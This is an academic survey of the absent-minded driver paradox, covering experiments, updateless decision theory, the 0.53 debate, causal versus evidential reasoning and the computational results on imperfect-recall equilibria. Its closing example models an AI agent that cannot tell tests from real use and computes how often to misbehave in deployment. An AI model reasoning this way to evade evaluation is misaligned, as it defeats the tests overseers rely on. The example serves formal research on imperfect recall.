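In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan removed the time limit and let subjects randomize in both stages. The subjects, 144 students in Jena, filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. In the planning stage, one urn served both intersections. In the action stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and subjects filled a new urn each time. To make individual maps harder to remember, the experimenters showed each set of payoffs in four colours.

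For half of the subjects, the urn filled first applied to the first intersection. For the others, chance decided which urn applied where. This random assignment reproduces Gilboa's coin toss with one person, so nobody else's money is at stake. If subjects had filled both urns at once, they could have put only "continue" balls in one and only "exit" balls in the other, as in Gilboa's asymmetric equilibria. The long series of similar maps made it difficult to coordinate the urns this way, and the subjects' choices showed no sign that they did.

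Ten sets of payoffs could produce the paradox. For all ten, and in all four groups of subjects, the average probability of continuing was lower in the action stage than in the plan, and 37 of the 40 differences were statistically significant. The probability in the action stage was 69% of the planned probability when the urns applied in order, and 85% when chance decided the order.

One map had the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. With the urns in order, subjects who also had to guess their location planned to continue with an average probability of 78%, then chose 44%. Those who did not have to guess planned 77% and chose 53%. The 44% matches the time-consistent rule of 4/9, but the other group's result suggests this is a coincidence.

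A drop on this map does not by itself count against Gilboa's solution, because the best plan is to continue with a probability of 67%, and someone who takes his other choice as fixed at 78% does better to exit now. On the map with payoffs of 20, 50 and 30, the best plan is to continue with a probability of 75%. The subjects who had to guess where they were planned 63% and then chose 42%, but they would have gained by continuing more often if they had taken their other choice as fixed at either figure. Gilboa's equilibrium therefore does not describe what they did, although it could still describe what they should have done. The order of the stages may explain part of the drop, because every subject planned first, and continuing became less common as the action stage went on, even when chance decided the order of the urns.

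The guesses suggest another explanation. On the driver's map, with the urns in order, subjects continued with a probability of 84% after guessing they were at the first intersection and 32% after guessing the second. Some of this gap could reflect real memory. But when chance decided the order, a guess carried no information, and subjects still continued about 11 percentage points less often after guessing "second".

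Levati and colleagues infer that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. This would also explain an odd result on a map with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, where the best plan is to exit at once. The average probability of continuing rose from 2% in the plan to 23% in the action stage, although continuing on this map makes sense only for someone sure of being at the second intersection. Someone who acts on a guess about where he is doesn't weigh the two intersections by their probabilities, unlike the driver in both Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation and Gilboa's.

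## Updateless decision theory and later accounts, 2009 to 2026

Gilboa's agents, like Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, need a probability of being at the first intersection before they can weigh continuing against exiting. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a decision maker needs no such probability, because he follows the policy that looks best from the initial standpoint, without first updating on his present situation. The computer engineer Wei Dai applied UDT to the driver in 2009, in response to Aumann, Hart and Perry. UDT and the two-agent game are worth comparing, but Dai was not responding to Gilboa, and nothing suggests that either idea influenced the other.

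### The drive as a program

In UDT, the trip becomes a short program that calls the same decision procedure at each intersection:

1. Draw a random number and pass it to the procedure. If the procedure returns "exit", the payoff is 0.
2. Otherwise, draw a new random number and pass it to the same procedure. The payoff is 4 for "exit" and 1 for "continue".

The procedure receives only the random number, so it cannot distinguish the two calls, and a policy can only specify which numbers lead to an exit. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 3, which gives nine equally likely pairs. If the procedure exits only on a 1, three pairs pay 0, two pay 4 and four pay 1, for an average of 4/3. Exiting on none of the numbers, or on two of them, averages 1. With a finer range of numbers, the best policy is still to exit on one third of them, so the probability of continuing is p = 2/3.

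The driver can do this calculation at an intersection as well as in the bar, because it does not depend on where he is. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver brings a plan from the bar and checks that he cannot improve on it, but an updateless driver needs to do neither. Wei Dai thought this simpler, but conceded that it was not very satisfying as an account of belief. A driver at an intersection presumably has some opinion about which one it is, and under UDT his choice does not depend on that opinion.

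Recalculating the plan can also go wrong when two plans tie. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, discuss a player who sees whether chance has moved left or right. He can stop for a payoff of 2, or go on to a point where he has forgotten the move and must guess it. In the symmetric version, a correct guess gives a payoff of 3 and a wrong one gives −6. One best plan is to go on only after "right" and then guess "right", and the other is to do the same with "left". Both have an expected payoff of 2.5. A player who forgets which plan he chose cannot recover it by recalculating, and Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent one might always stop. A computer program can break ties the same way every time it is called, but a person might not. The absent-minded driver does not have this problem because his best plan is unique.

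### A road with three equilibria

On the original road, UDT and the symmetric equilibrium of Gilboa's game agree on p = 2/3. An invented road separates them. Let the first exit pay 1, the second exit 0, and driving past both 2. From the bar, a rule p is worth 1 − p + 2p². In the two-agent game, the shared payoff is

1 − (p + q)/2 + 2pq,

which rises with p at the rate 2q − 1/2. An agent therefore does best to exit if the other's continuing probability is below 1/4, and to continue if it is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4 he is indifferent. This gives three symmetric equilibria.

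| Continuing probability of both agents | Payoff | What happens if one agent alone changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Continuing can only take him to the second exit, which pays 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | Nothing, because continuing and exiting tie |
| 1 | 2 | Exiting gives up the 2 at the end of the road |

An updateless driver picks p = 1. Gilboa's agents may do the same, but they may also be stuck at p = 0, where each exits because the other does. A third equilibrium, p = 1/4, has the lowest expected payoff of any p when judged from the bar, but neither agent can improve on it alone.

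Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver also chooses p = 1 at the planning stage, and so avoids the worse equilibrium. Gilboa could get the same result by assuming that the agents play their best symmetric equilibrium, but that would amount to letting them plan together.

The accounts also differ on the original road if the driver cannot randomize. Gilboa's game then has no symmetric equilibrium, but under UDT the driver should still always continue. The updateless driver ignores the apparent gain from exiting at an intersection, because a policy of exiting would take him off the highway at the first exit.

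### The case for 0.53

Unlike proponents of UDT, Milano and Perea argue that the driver should update and that he learns something when he reaches an intersection. They keep a single driver in both of their models because they doubt that one of Gilboa's agents can hold the other's choice fixed.

In one model, the driver may overlook either exit, both, or neither, and he drives past any exit he overlooks without remembering it. Noticing an exit rules out the case in which he overlooks both. In that case he would reach the motel whatever his plan, so ruling it out cannot change which plan is better. Gilboa's agent keeps to his plan for the same reason.

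If the driver overlooks each exit independently with probability m, a plan to leave at any exit he notices is worth 4m(1 − m) + m², which is the original payoff curve with m in place of p. His inattention replaces the random device. Milano and Perea acknowledge that this is a different scenario, since the original driver notices every intersection he reaches.

Their other model keeps the story. It combines the three possible endings of the trip with two time periods, giving six possibilities. In one of them, the driver has already turned off into the dangerous area by the second period. Seeing an intersection rules this out. Milano and Perea give the two periods of each trip equal weight and apply Bayes' rule. The probability of being at the first intersection is then 1/(1 + p), as it is for Gilboa's agent, and the expected payoff is

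(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This expected payoff is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is 1.67, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. The driver who arrived at p = 4/9 also considered changing his rule for both intersections, but he held fixed his belief about which intersection he was at, whereas here that belief changes with the rule.

Participants in the 2009 discussion of UDT had already derived 0.53, and one of them objected to it. The formula gives the right odds for bets on the payoff that are offered separately at every intersection. But when used to choose p, it counts some trips twice, because a trip through both intersections involves two decisions but yields only one payoff. Evaluated from the bar, p = 0.53 has an expected payoff of about 1.28 per trip and yields about 1,148 over 900 trips, compared with 1,200 for p = 2/3. The average payoff per intersection visited is higher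 only because there are fewer visits, about 1,375 instead of 1,500. This objection seems decisive for a driver who wants the highest payoff from his trips.

Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is best for a driver who must commit himself in advance, but they defend 0.53 for a driver who chooses on the road. Their argument uses bets offered to a driver who uses p = 2/3 and gives the dangerous area a probability of 1/3 both in the bar and on the road. In the bar he accepts a bet that pays $1.90 if he avoids the dangerous area and costs $2.20 if he ends there. At every intersection he accepts another that pays $2.10 if he ends there and costs $1 if he doesn't. If he avoids the dangerous area, he wins $1.90 and loses $1 twice. If he ends there, he loses $2.20 and wins $2.10, so he loses 10 cents in either case.

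Milano and Perea prove that the driver is safe from such pairs of bets only if his odds of avoiding the dangerous area double when he sees an intersection. In the example, the odds should rise from 2:1 to 4:1, at which point he would refuse the second bet. They conclude that only their solution protects him. But the proof concerns his beliefs and does not determine which p he should choose. Gilboa's agent, using p = 2/3, also goes from 2:1 to 4:1 and so meets the condition. A driver who expects in the bar to use 2/3 and then switches to 0.53 does not meet it, because his odds on the road are only about 2.2:1.

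### Causal and evidential reasoning

The disagreement over 0.53 is partly about what a choice at one intersection implies for the other. A driver who follows causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, so he holds his choice at the other intersection fixed. A driver who follows evidential decision theory judges an act by what he should expect given that he performs it, so he assumes he makes the same choice at both intersections.

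Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, combines these theories with two ways of forming beliefs, called thirding and halving. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), without remembering any earlier waking. Thirders give heads a probability of 1/3, and halvers give it 1/2. For the driver, thirding corresponds to counting visits, and halving to dividing each trip's probability among its intersections. Schwarz finds that the four combinations lead to "interestingly different solutions". The table gives the probabilities of continuing for a driver who can randomize and trusts the stated chances of his randomizing device.

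| Beliefs | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 2/3 | about 0.53 |
| Halving | about 0.74 | 2/3 |

The causal thirder reaches 2/3 because he is indifferent there between continuing and exiting, while the evidential halver reaches it because he finds every other rule worse. The causal halver's expected gains and losses from continuing balance at about 0.74. If q is his probability of continuing at the other intersection, he gains 4 − 3q by continuing at the first intersection, where he believes he is with probability 1 − q/2, and loses 3 by continuing at the second, where he believes he is with probability q/2.

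Even this rule disappears if halving also changes what the driver expects of her randomizing device. Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* considers a simplified case in which the payoff is 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise. When she plans at the bar, tossing a fair coin is best and gets her home a quarter of the time. But a halver who thinks she is at the first intersection gives the coin only a 1/3 chance of landing on "continue". She values continuing without a toss at 1/2, compared with 1/4 for the toss, because it avoids this apparent handicap. If she decides to continue for certain, though, she will never get home and any other rule looks better, so no choice of coin is stable.

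The causal approach also applies when one choice depends on another for reasons other than forgetting. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Causal reasoning usually favours taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed, but the best policy from the start is to take only the closed box.

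In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a person facing Newcomb's problem who thinks there is a 1/2 chance of being the predictor's simulation. Even by causal reasoning, taking one box is then worth $499,500 more on average than taking both. Like Gilboa's agent, this person acts in one of two roles without knowing which. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs make the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner whenever the other choices vary smoothly with the person's own policy. If the dependence has jumps, sometimes no reasonable beliefs make that policy acceptable.

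### How far an equilibrium can fall short

A causal thirder's best plan always passes his own test, but much worse plans may pass it too. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show that a plan passes, and so is a causal equilibrium, if and only if it is a first-order point of the payoff seen from the start. With a single probability p to choose, this means that the payoff curve is flat at p, or slopes down at p = 0, or slopes up at p = 1. On the road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, the slope is 4p − 1. It is negative at p = 0, zero at p = 1/4 and positive at p = 1, so all three are causal equilibria.

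*Imperfect-Recall Games* includes a longer highway where only the third exit has a nonzero payoff, 6. Always exiting gives the driver 0 but is a causal equilibrium, because continuing once would only take him to the second exit, where he also gets 0. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 8/9.

The driver who always exits on this highway is not in an evidential equilibrium, since he would gain by changing his rule at every intersection. With a single information set, the evidential equilibria are exactly the best plans, so they agree with UDT. With several information sets, an evidential equilibrium can also be worse than the best plan. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a player with two information sets reaches an evidential equilibrium worth 1. Changing her behaviour at either set alone does not help, but changing it at both would raise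 her payoff to 5/4. An updateless player would find this plan because she chooses the whole policy at once.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of forgetting by dividing a player's payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. The original driver would get 4 with perfect recall and gets 4/3 under his best plan, so the ratio is 3. On the invented road, the best plan earns 2, the most possible, so the ratio is 1. If the driver instead plays the equilibrium where he always exits, the ratio is 2, and the whole loss comes from failing to coordinate with himself. Berker and colleagues prove bounds on the ratio under best play, based on how often a player can re-enter an information set and on the role of chance. For equilibria, they prove bounds in a narrower class of games, using methods developed to measure how much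 a group loses when its members choose independently.

Researchers still look for equilibria because best plans are hard to compute. In their 2026 benchmarks, Tewolde and colleagues tried several methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28% of them. In the results listed individually, the methods that search for causal equilibria found the best plan wherever the solver had established it. But on one randomly generated problem, the solver found a plan worth 1.00 before it ran out of time, and the other methods typically reached values between 0.92 and 0.95. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem on which all of these methods end arbitrarily far below the best plan.

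One of their simplest examples resembles the driver's problem. An AI agent faces up to two tests that it cannot distinguish from real use. There is a 4/5 chance of a first test and, if the agent passes, a 4/5 chance of a second. Misbehaving in a test ends the process with a payoff of 0. In real use, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well.

Always misbehaving is worth 2 and is a causal equilibrium. If the agent behaved well just once, it would lose 9 with probability 1/5, when the situation was real. With probability 4/5 it would pass the first test and gain 2, because it would then have only a 1/5 chance of reaching real use without a second test. The expected loss of 1.8 outweighs the expected gain of 1.6. The best plan, behaving well about 55% of the time, is worth about 2.43.
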